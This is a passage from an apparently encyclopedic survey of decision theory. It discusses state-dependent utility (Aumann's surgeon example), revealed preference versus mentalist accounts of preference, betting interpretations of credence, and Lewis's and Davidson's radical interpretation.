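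### Aumann's letter to Savage

The economist Robert Aumann gave a more painful example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's retelling, the husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets on the operation.

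Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to her death. In all four, £*x* has a utility of *x* to him if she survives.

| Mr. Smith if she dies | Utility of £*x* if she dies | His credence that she will die | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| more cautious | √*x* | ½ | different answers at different stakes |
| ascetic | −*x* | ⅓ | her death is less likely than an impossibility |
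| devastated | the same for every *x* | ½ | her death has a probability of 0 |
| downhearted | *x*/2 | ½ | her death has a probability of ⅓ |

The cautious husband's bets violate the Probability Principle, the axiom that which of two events he prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. Suppose he can bet either on his wife's death or on her surviving and a particular one of five balls being drawn from an urn, which he gives a probability of 1/10. If the prize is £100, he bets on her survival and the ball, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and ½ × √100 is 5. If the prize is £9, he bets on her death, because ½ × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is 0.9. The ascetic husband satisfies the Probability Principle but would rather bet on something impossible than on his wife's death, because he would not want the winnings if she died. He violates another axiom, which requires him to prefer more money to less in every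 state if he prefers it overall. In both cases, a decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong.

The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The decision theorist would tell Mrs. Smith that her devastated husband is certain she will survive and that her downhearted husband thinks survival twice as likely as death, though both actually think her chances are even. Baccelli concludes that only one inference from bets is safe: if it matters to someone what he would win if an event happened, he gives that event a probability above zero.

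State-independent utilities are simpler than state-dependent ones and predict the same choices, but Baccelli argues that this justifies the usual method only if the aim is prediction. A constructivist could reply that there is no fact about Mr. Smith's credence that the method leaves out. But Mrs. Smith wants to know how likely her husband thinks she is to survive, and it is hard to believe that her question has no answer just because he would enjoy money less as a widower.

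Savage replied to Aumann by describing the outcomes more finely. If the outcomes are "£50 and she survives" and "£50 and she dies", Mr. Smith can give them different utilities while each keeps the same utility in every state. But Savage's system then requires Mr. Smith to rank an act that gives him "£50 and she survives" in every state, including the one in which she dies. This is a worse form of the cook's omelet problem, because the outcome now contradicts the state. Baccelli adds that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although Savage had presented the relevant axioms as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet.

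Several decision theorists no longer try to separate probability from utility. They use weaker axioms to give each outcome in each state a single value that combines the two. These values are enough to predict many choices, but not to answer Mrs. Smith's question. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) also allows utility to depend on events within Savage's framework, and the probabilities in its representation are not unique.

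### Influencing the state

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that we study choices in which people can affect which state occurs. Their influence makes bets harder to interpret. If we offer an archer $100 for missing a target, he can miss on purpose, so we can infer little about how good he thinks his aim is from his willingness to take the bet. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The archer's influence also gives us new information, because he will use it to bring about the states in which his prizes matter most to him.

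Suppose the archer's chance of hitting the target is ½ under one contract and ¾ under another, because he responds to the prizes. We can try to redescribe him as we did the walker, doubling his utilities if he hits and multiplying them by ⅔ if he misses. Under the first contract, the probabilities of ½ and ½ become ¼ and ¾. Under the second, ¾ and ¼ become ⅜ and ⅜, which add up to only ¾. Scaling them up to add up to 1 would raise the value of that contract by a third and leave the other unchanged, which could change his preference between them. With two states and two different pairs of probabilities, the only multipliers that keep the probabilities adding up to 1 under both contracts are 1 and 1.

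Baccelli proves a general result of this kind. It requires the person's acts to produce as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. With two states, two different lists are enough. The proof assumes that using one's influence doesn't itself lower utility and that every state always has some chance of occurring. It also assumes that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the act that led to it. This assumption is weaker than Savage's, but we can't verify it by observing choices either.

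Drèze's remedy relies only on choices, but of a kind that Savage's theory does not cover. It does not help Mrs. Smith, whose husband cannot affect the operation, or anyone who wants an economist's forecast of next year's growth. It may also be hard to tell from someone's choices whether she can affect the states. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the bets of a person who can affect them need not conflict with Savage's framework. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that if probabilities can vary with the act, infinitely many further descriptions fit the preferences of an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

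### Asking about outcomes that nobody can choose

Karni and the economist David Schmeidler suggested finding the utilities separately, by asking people to rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities. The downhearted Mr. Smith, for example, could rank lotteries on outcomes such as "£100 and she survives" and "£0 and she dies". Since each lottery fixes the chance that she survives, he can set aside his own estimate of it.

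The standard gamble then gives his utilities. We set "£100 and she survives" at 1 and "£0 and she dies" at 0. Suppose he finds "£0 and she survives" as good as a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst, and "£100 and she dies" as good as a 1% chance of the best and a 99% chance of the worst. An extra £100 is then worth 0.02 to him if she survives and 0.01 if she dies. When we offer him real bets, he is indifferent between winning £50 if she survives and winning £100 if she dies. Both prizes are worth 0.01 to him in the state where he would receive them, so he must think the two states equally likely.

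This method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands, provided that each one's real and imaginary preferences agree about what he would want in each state. It cannot find the devastated husband's credence, because no sum of money matters to him if his wife dies, but it does show why his bets are uninformative. If he were sure that she would survive, he would ignore real prizes that depended on her death but still care about them in the imaginary lotteries. He ignores them in both, so the zero probability of her death in Savage's analysis does not measure his opinion.

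Baccelli thinks this success requires some preferences that don't correspond to any choice, even a hypothetical one. We can ask what Mr. Smith would choose if he believed that his wife had a 30% chance of survival. But preferring "£100 and she survives" to "£0 and she dies" means comparing a situation in which she is certain to survive with one in which she is certain to die. Nobody could face that choice, because the options require incompatible beliefs about the same operation. Each option is at least possible, unlike some of the acts in Savage's reply to Aumann. Elliott's version of Ramsey's method also relies on such comparisons, for example whether hot soup on a wet day is as good as ice cream on a dry day.

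We could also ask Mr. Smith how likely he thinks his wife is to survive. The decision theorist Robert Nau accepts that a person's true probabilities may be accessible only through such reports. Many economists distrust them, because what someone says may differ from the belief that guides his choices. The imaginary lotteries avoid part of this objection, because they tell us how much the money would matter to Mr. Smith in each state, while we still infer his credence from bets he is prepared to make. His report and the inferred credence would support each other if they agreed, but if they disagreed, we would have to decide whether he had misreported his confidence or misjudged how he would feel.

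### People with more than one probability function

In 2015, Baccelli argued that choices alone could not separate probability from utility for a person who cannot influence which state occurs. The 2019 reappraisal qualifies this conclusion, because her choices may reveal more about her beliefs if she does not maximise expected utility.

Suppose the walker has no exact credence in rain and considers every probability from ½ to ¾ reasonable. She judges each act by whichever of these probabilities gives it the lowest expected utility, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. She uses ½ when she considers a bet on rain and ¾ when she considers a bet against it. She can't affect the weather, but the probability in the formula changes with the act, just as it did for the archer. By the same calculation, doubling her utilities in rain and multiplying them by ⅔ in dry weather would turn ¾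 and ¼ into numbers that add up to ¾ rather than 1, so this redescription fails.

Baccelli shows that many other alternatives to expected utility theory have the same feature. The result still requires that utilities not depend on the act, and it does not help with people who have a single probability function and maximise expected utility. Whether choices can reveal a person's beliefs therefore depends partly on what those beliefs are, which Baccelli considers an admission of failure for the project of founding beliefs on choices. Even when the numbers are unique, they may not measure belief alone. The walker may use a range from ½ to ¾ because her evidence about the weather is poor, or because she dislikes uncertainty and judges her options pessimistically.

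### The same problem in Jeffrey's theory

In the cases so far, one outcome needed different utilities in different states. In Jeffrey's theory each proposition has only one utility (its desirability), but preferences still don't determine the probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that a person's ranking of propositions determines only the product of each proposition's probability and utility. They use this result to argue against attempts to work out someone's beliefs from physical facts alone.

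*Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* credits the result to Bolker and Gödel. It is easiest to state if we give a utility of 0 to the sure proposition, which is true whatever happens. If *p* and *u* are the probability and utility of any proposition, we can choose a number *c* and replace them with

*p*_new = *p*(1 + *cu*) and *u*_new = *u* / (1 + *cu*).

Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and that the walker would welcome sun, dislike rain and be indifferent to news of cloud. With *c* = 0.5, the numbers change as follows.

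| | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.667 |
| Cloud | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.35 | −0.857 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

Sun is less likely than cloud in the old numbers and more likely in the new ones, but her preferences are the same in both. Sun is still the best news and rain the worst, and "sun or cloud" is still in between, though its utility falls from about 0.46 to 0.375. The new probabilities add up to 1 because each one changes by *c* × *p* × *u*, and the products *p* × *u* add up to the utility of the sure proposition, which is 0.

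*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counts a change as notational only if a single conversion applies to all credences. This change fails that test. Cloud and rain have the same probability before it and different probabilities after it, because the conversion also depends on how much the walker wants each of them.

This freedom has limits. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. The other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. They hold that her preferences leave open which she thinks more likely. But if the two are equally good news to her, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their order cannot change. The formula can reverse the order only if she also cares where it snows.

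The number *c* must also keep 1 + *cu* above zero for every proposition that has some chance of being true, or some new probability would be zero or negative. If the weather is all that matters to the walker, *c* can be anything between −1 and about 1.17, and her credence in sun can be anything between 0 and 0.65. Suppose she also considers a cure for a friend's illness, which would be a hundred times as good as sun, and the friend's death, which would be as far below neutral as the cure is above it. Then *c* must be between −0.01 and 0.01, and her credence in sun must be between 0.297 and 0.303. Her credences about the cure and the death remain much less definite.

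If her utilities have no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0 and her probabilities are unique. Both limits must be absent, because a small enough positive *c* still works if the utilities have a lower limit. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unbounded, and note that some philosophers consider such preferences irrational. The example of the friend suggests that ordinary probabilities can be nearly unique without unbounded preferences, if the person has some very strong hopes and fears.

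The other ways of making the probabilities unique resemble the remedies for Mr. Smith. Joyce adds the person's comparisons of confidence to her preferences, and so takes some facts about belief as given. Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Such preferences about news are natural, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that we can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not between the two conditionals.

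## Whether preference is choice behaviour or a mental attitude

Mr. Smith could rank imaginary lotteries on his wife's survival, and a dinner guest could prefer one conditional to another, but nobody could act on either preference. If a preference is a judgement, these are ordinary preferences, since they are facts about what someone thinks. But they do not exist if preferring something means choosing it or being ready to choose it, and so they cannot be used to separate probability from utility on that view.

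### A ranking from a record of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from choices alone. Earlier economists, such as Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks, had already replaced utility in the sense of pleasure with a ranking of options, but nobody can observe a ranking either. Samuelson started from one restriction on choices, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses one item when she could have had another, she never chooses the second when she could have had the first. (This version ignores ties.)

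Suppose we watch three people choose from every possible selection of a large, a medium and a small apple.

| Apples on offer | Someone at home | A polite guest | Someone who goes in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, medium, small | large | medium | large |
| large, medium | large | medium | large |
| medium, small | medium | small | medium |
| large, small | large | small | small |

The person at home satisfies the axiom. Only one ranking, with the large apple first and the small one last, fits all four of her choices, so equating her preferences with her choices seems harmless.

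The guest violates the axiom by taking the medium apple when the small one is available, and then the small apple when the medium one is available. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices.

The third person's choices from pairs form a cycle, but they do not violate the axiom, because each pair comes up only once. She violates the axiom when she takes the large apple from all three, because she took the small one when only the large and small ones were on offer. Taking the medium or the small apple from the three would also have violated it.

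An observer who sees only some of a person's choices could therefore miss a circle. Hendrik Houthakker's stronger axiom of 1950 excludes circles directly, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed, as Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

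This example, like the earlier choice between fruits, comes from Amartya Sen. A consistent ranking of more detailed options would again fit the guest's choices, but Dietrich and List note that he may instead follow a rule of politeness, or want his hosts to think well of him. All three explanations fit his column of the table, and if a theory of choice is only about choices, they are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the guest would give different reasons for his choices in each case, and might behave differently in other situations. For example, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple once his hosts have left the room.

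### The case for leaving out the causes

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of the behavioural view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List find three claims in the paper: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent people as maximising something. On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists can't refute an economic model, because the model doesn't describe minds or brains.

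A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) agrees that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two fields are about entirely different things. For example, nobody could disprove a theorem about prime numbers by studying cats. But the two sides dispute whether economics and psychology are about different things, so this principle favours neither side.

A better argument for the behavioural view is that it covers more kinds of choice. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of a sense of duty and after long deliberation. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that psychologists agree that people choose in different ways in different circumstances, though they disagree about much else about choice. If we make no claim about what causes these choices, we can use one model for all of them, provided they are consistent enough.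 Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, which presumably do not deliberate as people do. A theory that required every preference to be a considered judgement would exclude these animals and many of the purchases economists study.

The disadvantage is that preferences no longer seem to explain choices. If "she prefers coffee" means that she chooses coffee, her preference can't explain why she chose it. The economist Ian Little answered in 1949 that "the terrain of England really is explained by a map of England", although the map contains nothing but information about the terrain. Vredenburgh (2020) develops this idea in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, where a choice is explained by the pattern it fits rather than by its cause.

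Beck objects that economists do treat preferences as causes. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea. She also chooses a gamble that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise over the same gamble with tea. The independence axiom connects the two preferences, so if she came to prefer tea, we would expect both choices to change.

But if her first preference is only her first choice, we could change it just by making her hand go to the wrong cup. Beck compares this with the lemonade vendor in *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and picking up another one. Her choice between the gambles would stay the same, and to change both choices we would have to change whatever produces them.

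This is a strong objection to treating a preference as a choice that causes other choices. It does not affect the view that a preference is a pattern of choices and that patterns are not causes, which is close to Vredenburgh's position. But on that view, economists who say that a change in preferences caused a change in behaviour need to reinterpret that claim.

### Choosing on a false belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, and subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. In ordinary speech, someone might say that she would prefer to stay at home but is going out because she promised. In Hausman's sense she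 prefers to go out, because her preference takes the promise into account. A total evaluation need not be careful, and may rest partly on a whim.

*Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* gives the simplest model of how such a ranking leads to a choice. An agent who knows everything relevant ranks several foods. Some constraint rules out bread, and she takes the remaining food she ranks highest. In this case we can infer something about her ranking from her choice if we know which foods were available.

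Hausman's main argument against the behavioural view is that someone may prefer one option to another and still choose the second, because she falsely believes the first is unavailable. Guala illustrates this with two restaurants. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there too, because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. If both men hear tomorrow that Pizza Vesuvio is open, we should expect only Tony to change restaurants, and we couldn't predict this from where they ate tonight.

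We could infer Tony's belief from his choice if we knew which restaurant he preferred, but his preference is what we were trying to find. Samuelson's theory avoided the problem by assuming that consumers were fully informed about what they were buying.

Hausman adds that we often explain choices by preferences among things the person can't choose. Someone votes for a candidate because she wants that candidate to win, although no single voter chooses the winner. A player in a game makes a move because of how she ranks the results her opponent could then bring about. If she had preferences only among her own moves, we could explain her move only by saying that she preferred it.

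Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replies that economists can accept what Thoma calls a limited mentalism. They should describe a person's options to fit her beliefs, and can still identify her preferences with her choices among options described in this way. Tony thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, so eating there was not one of his options, and we can't infer from his choice how he ranks it.

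Beck discusses another of Thoma's cases, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. We should record that Sam chose what he took to be avocado, and not conclude that he will eat wasabi again. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in the description of an option if in some situations the person's choice would depend on whether they believe the option has it.

This reply preserves the claim that preferences are choices, but it means that we cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone. Tony and Vincent now make different choices, as Hausman points out, but nobody could tell this by watching them walk into the restaurant. Economists have to ask people what they believe or make assumptions about it. This matters little in a supermarket, where most customers know roughly what is on the shelf, but it matters more when people buy insurance, because two customers may sign the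 same contract with different ideas of what it covers.

Beck thinks that Thoma's reply also brings desires back in, because the features that would change a person's choice are the ones her motives respond to. A list of those features is therefore a list of what she cares about. This is true, but an economist may be able to make the list without a theory of motives. If we tell some buyers that a car is noisy and others that it is quiet, we can find out that noise affects their choices without knowing why they mind it. On Thoma's reply, then, beliefs are mental states, and desires are only whatever makes some features of an option affect the choice.

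A person's actual choices also cover very few of the comparisons that a model needs. Thoma includes the choices the person would make, which Hausman considers a further concession. Someone who would choose toast over porridge is now in a condition that would lead her to choose toast if she believed she could have either. Hausman calls such a condition a mental preference. Thoma need not deny that the person is in some such condition, but refuses to say what it is.

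### Preferences as unobservable causes

Dietrich and List argue that we have the same kind of reason to believe in preferences as in electrons. They distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Economists could likewise use only choices as evidence while holding that the choices are evidence of something mental, as the term "revealed preference" suggests. The evidence for a theory can also change. Physicists worked for decades with a theory that required the Higgs boson to exist before they detected the particle.

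Dietrich and List's argument has three premises: our best theories of economic choice contain something that plays the role of a preference or a belief; in any normal science, we provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories need in order to be true; and economics is a normal science. They conclude that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist. They consider preferences and beliefs mental because these do what mental states do. A preference, for example, motivates action. A model may simplify them, as a geologist's model leaves out most of a real volcano's detail.

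A behaviourist could dispute whether the theories need preferences in addition to choices. For the person who chose apples at home, the ranking and the choices correspond exactly, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that the question looks purely metaphysical in such a case. The behaviourist can use the ranking as a shorter way of stating the choices and deny that it adds anything.

The argument is stronger for the polite guest, because several explanations fit his choices and he could tell us which is right. But he may be following a rule of politeness, in which case he has that rule in mind rather than a ranking of apples. Dietrich and List can accept this, since they reject Gul and Pesendorfer's demand that every theory represent people as maximising something. Their argument therefore supports realism about whatever mental states the best theory of choice turns out to contain, which may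 not be the preferences and utilities of current models.

### Explaining a choice and advising on one

The example of the walker's coffee may help explain why Okasha holds that we should treat credences and utilities as psychologically real when we describe people, but need the behavioural reading when we advise them. Suppose coffee matters to the walker only a quarter as much as the best prize, and caution makes her indifferent between coffee and the 50% ticket.

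If utility measures how much things matter to her, coffee has a utility of 0.25 and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5. Maximising expected utility would then require her to prefer the ticket, so her indifference between them would be a mistake. But her preferences meet every condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the theorem is no reason to criticise them. We would need a separate argument that she should maximise the average strength of her satisfied desires.

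If utility only represents her preferences, her indifference is not a mistake, and the reasons to follow the theory are just the reasons to accept the theorem's conditions.

The behavioural reading also leaves an adviser no grounds for criticising Jones for pouring away his whisky. Anyone who accepts Okasha's verdict must distinguish two meanings of "utility". If a psychologist finds that coffee matters to the walker a quarter as much as the best prize, a financial adviser can't simply put 0.25 into the formula.

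### Long descriptions and simple desires

Thoma accepts the aim of explaining choices by what people want and believe, but argues that the preferences in decision models are not the right states to use. In the main example, a man sees his flatmate drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available each time. He knows that she prefers the taste of coffee. On the second day she has an important meeting and thinks tea will make her less nervous.

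This is a good everyday explanation, but it does not give him a consistent ranking of "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", because she chose each over the other. He can't say that she is indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if she'd had to look for the drink she wanted. The outcomes in his model must therefore include the meeting. If the model is to cover other mornings, they may also have to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. The preference in the model is then between two long descriptions, whereas her desires are for simple things, such as the taste of coffee or calm nerves.

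Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to such long descriptions. On an ordinary morning, the same woman makes coffee half asleep, thinking only of how good it will taste. She still acts intentionally and for a reason. Making coffee instead of tea means she will leave the house five minutes later. The delay belongs in the model's outcome because on some days it would change her choice, but it is not part of what she intends. If she had had a meeting, she would have remembered it and reconsidered. Her choices can be as consistent as the model requires even if she never compares the complete outcomes.

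Some psychological theories describe choice in a similar way. According to decision field theory, a person considers one aspect of an option at a time and adds each evaluation to a running total. She decides when the total reaches a threshold, possibly before she has considered every aspect that could matter.

A defender of mental preferences could say that the half-asleep woman weighs everything unconsciously. Thoma is willing to call the process weighing, but sees no advantage in supposing that it produces a preference which then produces the choice, since it could produce the choice directly.

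Even when someone has a preference between complete outcomes, it explains very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another. If the child's reason is "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or helps to win a game. We can find out by looking at what the cards the child picks have in common, and this works just as well whether we treat the pattern as one of choices or of mental attitudes. Thoma extends the argument to utilities and probabilities, since in a model they apply to the same long descriptions of outcomes.

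Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than desires. The woman just drinks coffee one day and tea the next. The long descriptions come from the assumption that preferences don't change with the context, which is an idealisation on either view. Someone who models her mornings can distinguish only between days with and without a meeting, and accept that she may choose differently than expected when she has a sore throat. This is a sensible way to use a model, and it makes the descriptions much shorter. But it still assumes that she has evaluated "coffee on a day without a meeting", when, half asleep, she has only thought about coffee.

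Beck answers more directly that a preference could be the whole process that leads the woman to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it and part of it is inactive on most days. A preference need not be an ordinary desire or a conscious judgement. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, allows the whole process to count as a preference if economic theory specifies the role. It also leaves the details of the process open, so Beck thinks it is as general as the behavioural view.

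Beck adds that preferences understood in this way carry information about causes. Suppose we have seen the woman only on days without meetings. One utility function ranks coffee above tea every day, and another ranks tea higher only before a meeting. Both fit the choices we have observed. If a utility function only summarises those choices, neither is better, but if it describes the process behind them, at least one is wrong.

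This example counts against identifying preferences with past choices. Thoma also includes hypothetical choices. The two functions give different predictions about what the woman would drink before a meeting, so Thoma too can say that one of them is wrong. But the woman has not yet faced that choice, so something about her now must make one of the predictions correct.

### Dispositions with many possible causes

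Guala proposes that a preference is a disposition to choose, and that how it shows itself depends on what the person believes. Tony is disposed to go to Pizza Vesuvio if he thinks it is open, and he keeps this disposition while he eats at Pizza Bella Napoli, so his preference is not the same as his behaviour. Guala also denies that a preference is a psychological state of any particular kind, because different causes can produce the same disposition. The concept is abstract in the way that "fitness" is in biology, where one animal may be fit because it runs fast and another because it is hard to see.

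Guala gives committees as one example of how the same preferences can arise in very different ways. Suppose three members vote on whether to build a park, a library or a pool.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | park | library | pool |
| Member 2 | library | pool | park |
| Member 3 | pool | park | library |

The park beats the library, the library beats the pool, and the pool beats the park, each by two votes to one. The committee's choices form a circle, like those of the third person with the apples, although each member has a consistent ranking. A psychologist might explain the apple chooser's circle by what that person notices when comparing different pairs, but the committee's circle comes from the way it combines votes. Hausman accepts that an account of preferences as evaluations applies only to agents with the necessary mental capacities.

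Functionalists could say that the committee's disposition is a mental state too, because it plays the right role. Guala thinks that economists disagree about whether they should study the psychology behind people's choices, and that the functionalist reply makes this look like a misunderstanding about the word "mental". Functionalism was attractive partly because it promised that we could understand the mind without fully understanding the brain, whereas behavioural economists want to know about the mechanisms that produce preferences. On Guala's account, psychologists explain why people have the preferences they do, and choice theorists use those preferences to explain behaviour.

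Guala's and Thoma's views are more similar than their labels suggest. Both allow that a preference can have many different causes, and both need to know what a person believes before they can say what she prefers. Guala explains more clearly why hypothetical choices can be facts about someone now, but does not explain how to find out her beliefs. As with Mr. Smith, even a complete account of how she is disposed to bet may not determine what she believes.

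## How physical facts could fix what someone believes and wants

If a person's dispositions to bet do not determine what she believes, something else about her must. Many philosophers who have looked for it are physicalists, who hold that the physical facts determine all other facts, including what each person believes and wants. Their proposals differ mainly in how many physical facts they use. The simplest uses only the prices at which someone would bet, and the most ambitious also uses her evidence, her brain and what other people are like.

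### Credence as a betting price

On de Finetti's 1937 account, a person's credence in a proposition is the price she considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true. Suppose a bet pays £1 if it rains, and the walker would buy it at any price below 25p and sell it at any price above 25p. Her credence in rain is then 0.25. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, finds two ideas in this account. Her credence determines where the bet's value to her falls between nothing and £1, and the price she considers fair shows where it falls.

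The price someone will pay for a bet can misrepresent her credence when she cares about something other than the amount of money. If the walker has only 50p and the last bus home costs £1, she may sensibly pay 50p for the bet, because 50p won't get her home. Her credence in rain is still 0.25. Someone who disapproves of gambling would pay nothing for a bet on rain and nothing for a bet against it, so on de Finetti's account she has a credence of 0 in both, even though one of them must happen.

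Ramsey's method avoids the difficulty with money by measuring utilities first. But it still relies on gambles, and a gamble can affect the thing it is about. Someone deciding whether to buy a bet on a proposition has to consider how likely the proposition would be if she bought it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) point out in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that this can differ from how likely she thinks the proposition is. For example, a woman may be almost certain that she won't gamble this year, but a bet on this is worthless to her because buying it would itself be gambling, so she would lose. A pianist may be confident of staying calm on stage, but not if £10,000 depended on it.

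These problems hardly affect small bets on the weather, so betting prices can be a useful way to find out what people believe. But if a betting price can be an inaccurate measure of a credence, the credence must be something other than the price.

### A monk who wants nothing

Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but believes that Mount Everest is on the other side of the valley. He is a problem for any account that identifies credences with facts about a person's preferences. Elliott adds a second monk, giving us two monks, Zee and Zed, who want nothing but have different beliefs. Their preferences are exactly the same, so the difference between their beliefs must consist in something other than preferences.

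One reply is that nobody could be so indifferent, since even a monk would rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. Elliott thinks this doesn't help, because the same problem can arise for people with ordinary desires. The walker wanted some drinks more than others, for example, but the menu was too short to distinguish a credence of 0.15 in snow from one of 0.2.

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should take degree of belief as a primitive concept, understood through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision rather than defined in other terms. The monk is then no longer a counterexample, because there is no definition to refute. Their view is compatible with physicalism, since a concept can be undefined even if physical facts determine when it applies. But it doesn't explain which physical facts make one monk confident about Everest and another doubtful.

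Elliott replies that the monk's beliefs would have their usual effects if the monk wanted something. This keeps the connection between belief and preference but loosens it. Ramsey likewise called the degree of a belief a causal property, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The philosopher David Lewis argued similarly that a completely paralysed man can be in pain, even if it makes him do nothing, because he is in a state that makes other people wince and cry out. In the same way, the monk can be in a state that would lead most people to bet on Everest.

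We could also consider what the monk has seen. If he is looking at Everest on a clear day, it makes more sense to suppose he believes it is there than that he doubts it. Patrick Maher held that a person's credences and utilities are those that make the best sense of her preferences, but he allowed for other criteria of this kind.

### Lewis's procedure

Lewis combined typical causes and evidence in a general account of belief and desire. His problem, which he called radical interpretation, is to work out what an ordinary man named Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. These include how Karl's body works, what surrounds him, who his ancestors were and what he would do in other circumstances. We may not assume anything about his mind or what his words mean. Lewis used the idea of an interpreter only to make the problem vivid. He wanted to know how the physical facts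 determine the mental ones.

Lewis developed his answer over two decades and a dozen or so articles. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs it as a procedure with four steps:

1. Set out what everyday psychology implies about the typical causes and effects of mental states, and about which beliefs and desires it is reasonable to have.
2. Turn this into a definition of all the mental states at once, using no mental vocabulary.
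3. Find the physical states that come closest to having these causes and effects in human beings generally.
4. Check which of those states Karl is in.

Everyday psychology, in this sense, is like grammar in that people follow it without being able to state it, and stating it may require technical terms. It implies, for instance, that a round thing in front of someone's eyes typically causes an experience of something round, which typically causes the belief that something round is there. It also implies that if Karl's beliefs and desires make raising his hand a good option, they typically cause him to intend to raise it, and this intention typically causes his hand to go up.

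In the second step, Lewis defines beliefs and desires together, because everyday psychology explains each by mentioning the other, and defining them separately would be circular. Suppose everyday psychology consisted of one claim, that seeing dark clouds causes a belief in rain, which together with a desire to stay dry causes people to take umbrellas. If we replace the mental terms with "one state" and "another state", the claim becomes that dark clouds in front of the eyes typically cause one state, which together with another state typically causes people to take umbrellas. The belief and the desire are whichever brain states fit this description. A serious version would include thousands of such connections, and far fewer brain states would fit them all.

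Lewis thought that a systematic version of everyday psychology would look much like decision theory. It would represent Karl's beliefs by a probability function and his basic desires by a value for each possible world. When Karl gets new evidence, he conditionalises, discarding the possibilities it excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. He then does whatever has the highest expected utility. But Lewis did not believe that real people reason this well. He thought everyday psychology implies only that they have "a modicum of rationality", and that states count as beliefs and desires if they come close enough to the description.

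On this view, we assign probabilities and utilities to Karl's states to keep track of what causes those states and what they cause. The numbers are not in his head, just as a hot object does not contain the number we assign to its temperature. Lewis still considered himself a realist, because the states are real and cause what Karl does.

An interpreter also needs to know how Karl would behave if he had different evidence. If Karl is afraid of clowns, he is in a state that would make him run if he saw one, even if he never does. A mental state only has to have its usual causes and effects in most people, so it can have different ones in Karl. He may want fame although nothing he does suggests it, if he is in the state that makes most people seek attention.

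### Davidson's procedure

Donald Davidson's version covers language as well as belief and desire. It grew out of an argument by his teacher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that argument with a translator who hears an unfamiliar word, "gavagai", whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". The two are always present together, so the speaker's willingness to use the word can't settle which it means.

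In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's description of Davidson's method, an interpreter begins without knowing what a speaker, Karla, means or believes. The interpreter observes which of two sentences Karla would rather have true, and looks for a pattern in these preferences that identifies her expression for "not both". This is enough to define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's theory to find how strongly she believes each sentence and how much she wants it to be true. The sentences she believes strongly enough are the ones she holds true. The interpreter works out what the sentences mean only after this, using a principle of charity, which is to choose meanings on which most of the sentences she holds true are true.

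It is unclear how the interpreter could make even the first observation. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson remark, Karla may pick one sentence over another because she wants it to be true or because she already believes it.

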